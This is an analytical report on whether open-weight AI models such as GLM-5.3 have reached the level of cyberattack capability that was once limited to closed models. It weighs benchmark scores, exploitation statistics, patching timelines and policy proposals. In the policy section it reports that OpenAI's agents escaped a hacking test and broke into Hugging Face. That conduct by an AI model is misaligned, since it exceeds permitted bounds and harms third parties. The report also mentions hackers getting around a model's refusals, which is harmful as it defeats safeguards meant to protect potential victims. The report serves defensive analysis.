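Many crashes aren't new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technical commentary on the release, cites the CyberGym paper, in which people checked 759 crashes by hand and confirmed only 9 zero-days. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. This is impressive evidence that the models can find flaws, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws an attacker could use to break in.

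### What a score leaves open

ExploitBench gives partial credit, so a model's percentage score isn't the share of flaws it can exploit. If all 16 steps count equally, a model that crashed V8 with each of the 41 flaws but never got any further would complete five steps each time and score 31%, even though an attacker could use it only to cause crashes. Kimi K3's score is almost exactly the same.

Higher scores are just as ambiguous. A model would score 56% if it gained limited control with every flaw but never escaped V8's sandbox, and 55% if it fully exploited 14 flaws but only caused crashes with the other 27. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% could reflect either pattern, though only the second would interest a spyware maker. Anthropic's count of complete exploits shows that GLM-5.3 does sometimes exploit a flaw fully.

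GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 attempts, or 12%. Because it had ten attempts at each flaw, those successes could come from dozens of flaws or from as few as five.

Giving GLM-5.3 more time wouldn't have been enough for an attacker to catch up with Mythos 5. When Z.ai raised ExploitGym's time limit from two hours to six, GLM-5.3 went from 105 solved tasks to 130, while Mythos 5 gained more, going from 181 to 247. Kimi K3 nearly doubled its total, from 36 to 70, but remained far behind both.

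ExploitBench also leaves out much of what a spy has to do. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, it attacks the engine without the browser's outer sandbox, and it can fail unnoticed any number of times. An exploit against a minister's phone may have to work the first time, because a crash can alert the target and lead the phone's maker to the flaw. A model that does well on the benchmark might therefore still be inadequate for the attackers who most want this ability.

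### What remains of the head start

Tests on complete programs show more directly than any percentage score whether a model is capable enough for attackers. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws in the JavaScript engine and built a web page that combined them and could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

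An open-weight model carried out this attack, which was supposed to need a model like Mythos Preview. The result comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and an exploit specialist can contribute more in an hour than a beginner can. But Epoch AI, which sells no competing model, also saw GLM-5.3 find and exploit an unpublished flaw in Firefox. Anthropic didn't name the browser it tested, so both results may concern the same one. Defenders' head start over skilled attackers had probably ended for at least one major browser by the time Z.ai published the weights in late August.

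Chrome seems to be harder, since all of Epoch's attempts with GLM-5.3 failed. Yet in another Anthropic experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researcher had supplied the flaw, whereas Epoch's model had to choose its own. The difficult part with Chrome may therefore be finding a flaw worth exploiting, which is a different skill from finding one that crashes a test program. But there were only two experiments and their set-ups differed, so they aren't enough to confirm this.

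The head start is more likely to last for phones and closed-source operating systems. The best evidence comes from Windows, where Mythos Preview built exploits from published fixes and Opus 4.8 couldn't. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on open-source targets, but nobody has shown that it can do the same with only a compiled program to study. An attacker breaking into an iPhone would also have to defeat several more layers of protection, silently and without the source code.

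Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed this gap. It matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, but this is weak evidence because Kimi K3 also completed a simulated network, yet never achieved code execution on ExploitBench.

The lag gives a rough idea of how long the remaining advantage could last. By 17 September, at least one American model had a perfect score on ExploitBench. If open-weight models follow 4 to 7 months behind, as AISI measured in July, one should reach that level between about mid-January and mid-April 2027, or sooner if the American model was already several months old. GLM-5.3 improved quickly, which makes the early end of this range more likely.

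That would still not establish when phones will become easy to break into. A perfect score shows that a model can exploit 41 old flaws in one engine, and some attacks on phones may require capabilities that no model had in September. The flaws available to attackers will also have changed. Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing's participants with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If they fix a vulnerability before an open-weight model can exploit it, attackers who rely on such models can't use it against updated devices.

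## Whether the crossing shows in real attacks

In tests, open-weight models were probably good enough by mid-June 2026 to help a beginner attack neglected systems, and good enough by late August to turn Firefox fixes into exploits. If criminals are using them, attacks should have changed since then. Attackers who no longer need an expert to study each fix should exploit more flaws, and sooner after disclosure. Each attacker should hit more victims. More of the people breaking in should be beginners, and police who seize their computers should sometimes find an open-weight model on them.

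Attacks could also become faster and more numerous because attackers use closed models, or because defenders publish more flaws that attackers can exploit. Only evidence of the model used in an attack would show whether an open or closed model was responsible.

### More exploited flaws

On 13 November 2026, VulnCheck's count of flaws published that year passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). The share that attackers have exploited is steady at about 1.4%, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

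Cornelißen gives 1,363 newly exploited flaws for 2026 so far, 54% more than the 884 Garrity found for 2025, with seven weeks of the year still to go. Published flaws roughly doubled, from 48,150 in 2025 to 100,222 in VulnCheck's November count. If attackers had used a steady 1.4% of them, the number of exploited flaws would have doubled too, from about 670 to about 1,400. The actual increase was smaller because the share was higher in 2025, at about 1.8%.

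Two other lists also grew. The Google figures in the table come from *Google*, Greig's (2026) article for the news site The Record. Cisco Talos calculated the change in CISA's list, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

| List | 2025 | 2026 | Change in yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by 13 November | up 78% |
| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | up 67% |
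| CISA's KEV catalogue | – | – | up 37% |

A dash means Talos gives only the change. Google counts only flaws that became public and came under attack in the same period, which partly explains its smaller numbers. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts Google's increase at almost 100%, presumably based on a different comparison.

All three lists grew more slowly than the number of published flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) reports that the exploited share fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later. The number of published flaws grows partly for administrative reasons, because more organisations can now issue catalogue numbers, so the fall doesn't mean that attackers are falling behind. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, never shows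 one count as a share of the other.

Most of the rise in VulnCheck's figures seems to have come after June. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 10% more than in the previous half-year. If the November figure is based on the same definition, attackers exploited another 868 in the next four and a half months, more than twice the earlier pace. That would fit a crossing in the summer. But Zero Day Clock, which combines VulnCheck's list with several others, had only 674 for the first eight months, so VulnCheck's list would have had to double in the eleven weeks to mid-November. That is possible, but VulnCheck may also have used a broader definition in November.

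A real surge could also come from the rise in the number of flaws being fixed. By Talos's count, Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. With that many to choose from, attackers would probably exploit more flaws even if their tools hadn't improved. When Talos counted, attackers had exploited only three of the September flaws and one of the October ones, though they may exploit others later.

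Attackers have used flaws found by AI about as often as other flaws. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. But researchers had disclosed these flaws publicly, so the count doesn't cover flaws that attackers might be finding with their own models.

### Faster attacks, though not in the first month

The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity. But the fastest attacks did not multiply, as would be expected if models were turning fixes into exploits within hours. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. The speed-up seems to have come from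 flaws that used to go unexploited for many months.

However, these figures are a poor test of a summer crossing because they stop on 30 June, two weeks after GLM-5.2 came out and two months before GLM-5.3. The median fell before either model could have had much effect, so something else must explain most of the fall. For the same reason, the lack of extra early attacks doesn't count against a crossing in June or August.

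Google's analysts think the growth in exploitation comes from attackers quickly weaponising known flaws rather than from "a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare software versions and study fixes than to search for new flaws. GLM-5.3 did much the same in Epoch AI's Firefox test. But Google's data cover January to August, and Z.ai published that model's weights only near the end of that period.

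Google's example, the BeyondTrust flaw, is also weaker evidence than it looks. Greig reports that one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. Somebody posted a working exploit on the fourth day, so the later groups didn't need a model to write one. Attacks probably often follow a public exploit like this. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that when a public proof of concept existed, 88% of the attacks it looked at began within 48 hours of its publication, according to Cornelißen.

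AI could speed up attacks indirectly by increasing the supply of public exploits. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40% higher than in 2025. Much of the new material is useless. Fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear for prominent flaws, and the researchers most often reject a posting because it contains no exploit code.

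The evidence on speed for the autumn is mainly single cases. In September, for example, attackers began using a critical flaw in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code, one day after its disclosure (Arghire (2026), in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). Such quick attacks also happened before 2026, so a few examples can't show whether they have become more frequent.

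### Black October

In the second half of October, so many critical flaws became public that people began calling it "Black October". The most serious was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. They let a stranger run code on a web server.

*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that security teams at Calif and Wiz used two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, to find the flaws and build exploits. The models made it practical to exploit one flaw that a 2024 audit had found but PHP's maintainers had left unfixed, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

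Information leaked before the official fix was ready. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. Attackers may have known even sooner. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the official fix, and mass activity to shortly after the fix. The people behind the first attempts could have heard about the flaws from someone or found them independently, and it isn't clear from the attempts whether they used a model.

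Much of the visible disruption came from defenders protecting themselves. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly because their operators took them down to install the fix, rather than because of confirmed break-ins (Dowling (2026), *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*). Several security companies also reported exploitation attempts, some of them recorded by their sensors (Arghire (2026), *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). The sensor records show that attacks were under way, but not that anyone lost data.

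Even a single named case can be hard to classify. In the same week, GitLab fixed another flaw, which had been in its software since 2014 and let a stranger run code on the server. Attackers used it against Alpine Linux, an operating-system project. Alpine rebuilt the server and discovered that updating GitLab alone had left the flaw open in Ruby, the programming language GitLab depends on. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) describes the attack as exploitation, while *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) calls it an attempt, so a tally based on the first would count Alpine as a victim and one based on the second might not.

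### Lambert's second thoughts

A few weeks before these disclosures, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for just over a month, Nathan Lambert wrote that he thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected that there would have been more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He wrote that people who warned about open-weight models were in effect predicting unprecedented harm from the models already available, and that it would soon be clear whether they were right.

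On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what he called a forced industry update, which would be expensive and take hard work. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He observed that the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital products.

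His original test was too early to show much. Victims can take days or months to notice a break-in, and public accounts take even longer. Dream described the July attack on Taiwan's government about six weeks after it began. An attacker who started using GLM-5.3 in September might well be missing from all reports published by early October.

The test counts against the most alarming predictions. Lambert quotes Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, saying in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". If GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos, there should have been signs of a disaster by now. Anthropic's warning that the consequences "could be severe" is vaguer, so a month or two without such signs hardly contradicts it.

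October's events also give Lambert little reason to change his mind about open-weight models. Defenders found PHP2Shell with closed models, and the harm that followed would have been much the same if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, unless attackers used that model to build their exploits. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. Lambert doesn't consider this strong evidence, because criminals were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them.

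### Counting victims

Counting victims would measure harm more directly than counting flaws. Verizon's data on victims end in October 2025, too early to show any effect of the 2026 models. More recent counts of ransomware victims usually rely on the websites where gangs name organisations that refuse to pay, and these counts can rise without more attacks.

Suppose gangs name every victim who doesn't pay. Verizon found that 31% of victims paid, so 1,000 attacks would produce 690 names. If only 20% paid, the same 1,000 attacks would produce 800 names, 16% more. Anyone looking for the effect of open-weight models would need to see a much bigger rise than that. They would also have to divide the total by the number of active attackers, because a rise could mean more victims per gang or more gangs.

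### Whether attackers needed the help

Adrian Sanabria, who writes a newsletter for security staff, saw no increase in zero-day use in September. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026), his best guess at the reason was that "years old RCEs are keeping attackers well fed". An RCE is a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely. Like Allodi and colleagues, he assumes that attackers don't do extra work unless they have to.

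Garrity's figures support him on zero-days. The percentages imply that attackers exploited about 256 flaws on or before the day they were published in 2025, and about 116 in the first half of 2026, which is slightly fewer per month. The evidence that attackers rely on old flaws is more mixed. Talos found that more than a third of the flaws under active exploitation date from 2025 or earlier, so up to two-thirds date from 2026. Some ransomware groups also relied heavily on zero-days in 2025. Sanabria's explanation fits opportunistic attackers best, and he limits it to them.

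It also doesn't apply to the lowest threshold. An attacker with plenty of old flaws has no reason to ask a model for new ones, but may still want a model to find vulnerable machines and get an old exploit to work on them. Sanabria agrees that attackers already use AI where it works well, and he expects them to adopt it quickly if it can carry out a whole attack. He thought the cost might deter them until open-weight models could do this reliably. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs on AISI's networks cost about $42 each, but reliability is still a problem because the model failed most of its attempts.

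In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), Joshua Saxe points out that models have been able to help criminals deceive people for several years, yet crime has changed less than people feared and attackers "haven't completely revolutionized their operations". He adds that skilled and well-funded teams can already break into any organisation they choose, so they have less to gain from AI than defenders do.

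The comparison shows that an ability can be widely available without transforming crime. But deception may be a special case, because many criminals could already write a believable email, while few could build an exploit or find their way through an unfamiliar network. A model should change crime more when the skill it supplies is scarce. Saxe was also writing on 1 July, about two weeks after GLM-5.2 became available, so his remark that there had been no "huge discontinuity" describes the period before the model he had called an emergency in June.

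### Limits other than technical ability

A ransomware gang also has to sort the stolen data, negotiate with the victim, and turn the payment into money it can spend safely. If breaking in takes up a fraction *f* of the gang's working time and a model makes that part *k* times faster, the number of victims the gang can handle is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

Suppose breaking in takes a quarter of the time the gang spends on each victim. A model that does it ten times faster would let the gang handle only 29% more victims, and even instant break-ins would add just a third. A large improvement in hacking ability could therefore produce a small change in the number of victims. The effect would be bigger if models also took over some of the other work, as when the intruder in Addis Ababa had Claude estimate what his stolen data was worth.

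Attackers' lack of skill in using the models is another bottleneck. In June, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*) that many AI-written exploits and malicious programs in real attacks weren't very good. He said the skill needed to use AI on a massive scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so". This obstacle should shrink as models need less guidance, so it explains a delay better than a permanent lack of change.

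The risk of arrest also limits what criminals attempt, even those who run a model privately, because stolen data, ransom payments and accomplices can lead police to them. In September The Record reported that an operator of the Ryuk ransomware who had extorted $1.2 million was sentenced to two years in prison. Risky Business, a security news company, reported that European authorities had broken up the KillSec group and arrested members. Each additional break-in is another chance to make a mistake, so a careful criminal has a reason to attempt fewer than a model makes possible.

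### Attacks that leave no trace of the model

Axios reports that within about a week of the release of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals. The posts show that they wanted to use the model for hacking, but not that anyone used it to break into an organisation.

No published investigation seems to have traced a confirmed break-in to an open-weight model running on the attacker's own hardware. In the closest case, the man in Zhuhai may have used DeepSeek's online service, and nobody has publicly identified the model used against Taiwan's government.

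This lack of cases is partly due to how investigators find out which model an attacker used. A victim's records show commands and network traffic, which can look the same whichever model produced them. Often investigators can identify the model only from its developer's logs, so closed models would make up most of the known cases even if attackers used open and closed models equally.

The lack of traced cases matters more if investigators could often identify a private model. Suppose that they identify it in a fraction *d* of the attacks that use one. The chance that they have identified none after *n* such attacks is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* is 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attacks and less than 1% after 500. If *d* is only 0.1%, it is about 61% after 500. Nobody knows the real value, but OALABS needed luck to get the Addis Ababa intruder's files, which suggests that it is low. So the lack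 of a traced case is some evidence against very widespread use, but hardly any against a few hundred attacks.

Seized computers would provide better evidence, but it will come late. Ryuk was mainly active between 2018 and 2021, and its operator was sentenced roughly five years after the attacks. If cases against people who used GLM-5.2 take as long, court records about their computers will appear around 2031.

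### What attack data could settle

The 2026 data are enough to reject the idea that an open-weight model at about the level of Mythos Preview would cause immediate, unmistakable disaster. Attackers did exploit more flaws than in 2025, but the data can't show that open-weight models caused the increase. The data also don't refute the tests in which such models carried out attacks.

If years pass and hardly any attackers use open-weight models, that would count against a crossing, and the tests would probably have left out something that makes the attacks not worthwhile. Three months after GLM-5.3's release, slow adoption and slow detection are still enough to explain the apparent inactivity.

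Comparing open-source with closed-source software would help show whether attackers are using GLM-5.3. Its known successes in exploiting fixes are all on open-source software. If attackers are using it, exploitation within the first month should have risen after August for open-source software, and risen less for closed-source products with similar numbers of fixes and users. An equal rise in both would suggest better closed models, more published exploits or better detection. VulnCheck's figures for the second half of 2026 will be the first half-year totals to include the months after GLM-5.3's release, but a single total for all software won't separate these explanations.

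## Whether defenders can raise the level attackers need

How capable a model must be for an attack depends on the target, so whoever makes or runs the target can change that level. A model that takes two weeks to build an exploit is good enough if the software's users need a month to update, but too slow if they update within a week. Defenders can make the models' task harder or leave less time for it, even though they can't stop open-weight models from improving.

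### How each measure works

Faster updates shorten an exploit's useful life, though they don't make it harder to build. Browser makers have sped up updates the most. Firefox used to get one scheduled small update between major versions, which came out every four weeks, but in May 2026 Mozilla announced weekly small updates (Meehan, 2026, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*). Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*), and by July 2026 Google was testing two a week (Google, 2026, *Stronger with every update*).

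A finished fix that goes into the next scheduled update waits an average of a week if updates are two weeks apart, three and a half days if they are weekly, and less than two days if they come twice a week. GLM-5.3 needed at most 48 hours to attack each Firefox version, so Ament and colleagues doubt that weekly updates are frequent enough. Even two updates a week would leave some fixes public long enough for an attack.

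A released fix also doesn't protect users until their machines run it. Google needs one or two days to assess, fix, test and release, but Chrome then has to restart, and people put that off. On Macs, Chrome now restarts by itself when it has an update waiting and no windows open. Google is also working on replacing parts of the browser while it runs. Company computers can face further delays, because Windows Autopatch rolls updates out over seven days and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Microsoft now installs eligible monthly security updates without a restart by default, which removes the wait for a restart but not the rollout delay. Some of the rollout delay is deliberate, because updating machines in stages lets administrators catch a faulty update before every machine has it.

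If software makers keep a fix private until it ships, as Ament and colleagues recommend, attackers can't learn about the flaw from the fix's code. They have to find the flaw themselves or wait for the finished program. This is awkward for open-source projects, which normally develop in public. Secrecy is also risky if it delays the fix. The blogger jyn urges maintainers to keep flaws secret for less time, since an attacker can probably find whatever a defender can. A maker can follow both pieces of advice by hiding the code for a few days without delaying the release.

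Memory-safe languages prevent many of the flaws that attackers look for. In C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, and many browser exploits start with such a mistake. Languages such as Rust rule out most of these mistakes. Xiao and colleagues think that rewriting critical components in memory-safe languages would be a more durable defense than faster patching.

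The work is slow, though. Most of Chrome is still in C++, so Google is first replacing the parts with the worst security records, such as image decoders and font code. It is also adding protections to the old code. One is meant to neutralise up to 90% of cases of a common type of memory flaw in one part of the browser. Google expects such protections to bring diminishing returns within a few years.

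Rust also can't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Attackers are known to have used only two of the flaws credited to Anthropic. One of them, in the publishing software Ghost, let a stranger read the site's database by inserting commands into a query, a mistake programmers can make in any language. Memory-safe code therefore raises the capability attackers need much more for browsers and operating systems than for ordinary websites.

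Dividing a network into separate parts adds steps to an intrusion. In the earlier example of a 32-step intrusion, a model that got each step right 93% of the time finished about one run in ten. Ten more steps would cut that to about one in 20. But if the model got each step right 98% of the time, those ten steps would only lower its success rate from 52% to 43%. Extra steps alone help less as models become more reliable. Separation works better if it closes a route completely or if each crossing can trigger an alarm. The Toronto worm faced neither obstacle, because every machine on its network could reach every other.

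Taking a device off the internet can prevent a direct attack, however capable the attacker's model is. The first FortiGate campaign relied on management pages that anyone could open. If those pages had been offline, the attacker couldn't have guessed passwords on them without first getting inside some other way. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends reducing this exposure because patching faster is not enough, according to Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* (2026). Reducing exposure also helps protect old equipment that no longer gets updates, for which he thinks patching "will not always suffice", as Check Point quotes him. But some targets, such as a shop's website, have to stay online.

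### Four steps that have to fit

A head start protects users from a flaw only if defenders find it, fix it, ship the fix and get it installed before attackers can find it too. Suppose a closed model first becomes able to find a flaw on day 0 and an open-weight model on day *L*. If defenders find the flaw on day *d*, and fixing, shipping and installing take *f*, *s* and *i* days, they are in time when

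*d* + *f* + *s* + *i* ≤ *L*.

The table applies this to a browser and to an industrial device, such as a controller in a water-treatment plant, with a six-month lag. The dates are invented, but the browser dates are close to what Google reports for urgent fixes. The device dates are based on a maker that tests slowly and a plant that installs updates only during a planned shutdown.

| Event | Browser | Industrial device |
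|---|---|---|
| Closed model can find the flaw | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Defenders find it | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| The maker has a fix | Day 31 | Day 90 |
| The fix ships and becomes public | Day 32 | Day 150 |
| Users have installed it | Day 42 | Day 330 |
| Open-weight model can find the flaw | Day 180 | Day 180 |

Browser users are safe from this flaw with 138 days to spare, but the industrial device gets its fix 150 days too late. Finding the flaw sooner wouldn't have protected the device, because the last three steps take 300 days and defenders would have had to find the flaw 120 days before any model could.

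If a weaker model needs two days to exploit the flaw from the public fix, browser users are exposed from day 34 to day 42, and the device is exposed from day 152 to day 330. The device's exposure begins 28 days before an open-weight model could have found the flaw unaided.

Doubling the lag to a year would let the plant install the fix 30 days before an open-weight model could find the flaw. But attackers would still have 178 days to work from the published fix, unless the plant installed it faster or disconnected the device. Withholding strong models gives defenders more time to find flaws, which is already the fastest of the four steps for many of them.

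### How many of Glasswing's findings have fixes

In Project Glasswing, reviewing and fixing flaws has fallen far behind finding them. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, and maintainers had released fixes for 629 of these, or about 12%. Anthropic adds that a released fix may not be widely installed.

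Patrick Garrity gives a lower figure in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), using Anthropic's ledger, which had 7,349 entries. Poireault (2026) breaks them down in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Without duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 remained. Of these, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked fixed, and 193 had not yet been reported. Only 15 entries had been marked fixed since 8 September.

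The two totals are compatible. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*, the 629 include every reported flaw for which a project has since released a fix, even if its maintainers never replied, and 217 of those also have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The 629 is the better measure of progress. Garrity divides the 217 by all 37,966 candidates, which makes the record look worse than it is, since Anthropic hasn't told maintainers about most of those candidates.

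The number of duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in two months. Garrity also takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise therefore reflects poor sorting at Anthropic.

His main complaint is still justified. On 22 May, the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes, according to Openwall (2026), which runs a mailing list for security researchers. The share fixed has since doubled, but the number unfixed has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of the unfixed reports don't describe real flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 such reports by November. They had rejected 19, confirmed six as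 minor and not yet judged nine.

Anthropic says reports are slow because too few people are available to check findings. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offers projects free scans whose results they can check themselves. This gets reports out faster but moves the checking to maintainers, many of whom were already struggling.

AI could write more of the fixes, but it isn't reliable enough to do so alone. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models seldom blocked every way to reach a flaw without changing how the program behaved. The study didn't test simple flaws, and Google gets useful results with more supervision. Its agents propose several fixes, criticise them and write tests before a developer reviews the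 result. Two Chrome versions released this summer together fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

Google employs Chrome's developers and controls its updates, advantages that volunteer projects usually lack. Other large companies in Glasswing have also sped up their fixes. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many fixes as usual. The ledger leaves out what partners fix in their own products, so it understates the programme's total effect. But it probably gives a fair picture of open-source projects with few staff, and most of those had not yet fixed what Anthropic reported when GLM-5.3 was released.

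VulnCheck raises a different doubt, about whether these flaws matter to attackers. It has traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks on two. At the usual rate of 1.4%, about six would have been attacked. The low number could mean that attackers have little use for the flaws, or that defenders fixed them in time. But many of the flaws are too recent for attackers to have exploited them yet, so the number is poor evidence for either explanation.

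### When a fix helps attackers

Every fix that defenders publish during the head start turns a zero-day into an n-day for anyone who doesn't install it. A programme that finds thousands of flaws can therefore increase the danger to a hospital with old equipment while protecting most other people.

The usual reply is that leaving flaws unfixed is worse. Whether it is depends on three quantities. Let *r* be the chance that attackers would find the flaw by themselves, *p* the chance that they would exploit it once the fix is public, and *u* the share of users who still lack the fix when they do. Publishing lowers the expected number of victims if

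*pu* < *r*.

If attackers are certain to use a published fix to attack users who haven't installed it, publishing is better only when the attackers' chance of finding the flaw anyway is greater than the share of users without the fix at the time of the attack. That chance must be above 10% if 10% of users lack the fix, and above 90% if 90% do. The case for publishing is therefore convincing for browsers, but it can fail for industrial equipment, which is updated slowly, at least while attackers' own models are weak.

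It gets stronger as open-weight models improve, because *r* rises. Better models made the neglected PHP2Shell flaw practical to exploit in October. So makers of equipment that is slow to get updates should still fix flaws, but also tell customers how to isolate devices they can't update soon. Britain's NCSC expects so many fixes that it warned in May of a "patch wave". It advised organisations to turn on automatic updates wherever possible, including on embedded devices, according to SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* (2026).

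### What people conclude for policy

On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned in *The Defender's Window* that the next open-weight model seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Weeks earlier, OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by combining previously unknown flaws with leaked login details. Brockman concluded that every company's old systems have serious hidden weaknesses, which defenders must fix before attackers find them.

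GLM-5.3 was as capable as he feared, at least against Firefox, but the available attack data can't show whether it accelerated real attacks. His advice assumes that defenders can clear their backlog in the time left. The Hugging Face case also shows that finding software flaws isn't enough, because a software update can't make a leaked password safe.

Anthropic continues to restrict its strongest models. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access. This policy depends on important attacks still needing more ability than open-weight models have, which is plausible for phones and well-defended networks. It also depends on defenders using the extra months to install fixes, and Glasswing's open-source figures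 give reason to doubt that they do.

Saxe wants closed models' hacking abilities to be widely available, with monitoring to catch abuse. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, because he considers it more dangerous for the West's servers to depend on Chinese models. His case depends on defenders adopting AI faster than attackers do. He expects attackers to avoid closed models, where developers can watch them.

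The second assumption looks wrong so far. In the logs that Cisco Talos recovered, hackers mostly used closed models, and monitoring hardly slowed the man in Addis Ababa. Wider access would therefore also help some attackers. The first assumption is more plausible for software companies than for their customers, who fixed a smaller share of the flaws known to be exploited in 2025 than the year before.

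Saxe is right that restriction can hurt defenders. In June the Trump administration cut off all access to Mythos 5, then allowed it only for approved organisations, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. But the experts in that article think most companies can manage without such a model. In one batch of 18 curl flaws, the security company Aisle found six using a mix of models, while Mythos Preview found one. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that the restriction hurts defenders less than Saxe fears.

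Z.ai took a middle course by delaying GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The delay protects users only where defenders can finish their work in that time. In the browser example, the steps after discovery take 12 days, so fixes for flaws found in the first two days would reach users in time, but no fix for the industrial device would. The better argument for Z.ai's approach is that defenders with little money or no approval can keep the model, although attackers can too.

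Uren considers keeping dangerous models from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on tightening security. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, reached a similar conclusion in June. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) urges leaders to expose fewer systems, patch faster, replace unsupported technology, control access more strictly and rehearse their response to a break-in.

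This advice depends on most harm coming from attacks with low thresholds, which fits what Verizon and Mandiant record. It works regardless of which model an attacker has or when the next one is released. But it assumes that organisations will now do what they have neglected for years, since the agencies concede that the actions "are not new".

Money and deadlines might change that more than another warning would. jyn proposes public funding for hospitals and local governments, legal deadlines for fixing flaws, and penalties for organisations that ignore them. Some protective measures are also much quicker than patching. The plant in the example can't install its fix until day 330, but it could disconnect the controller on day 1 if the controller doesn't need to be on the internet.
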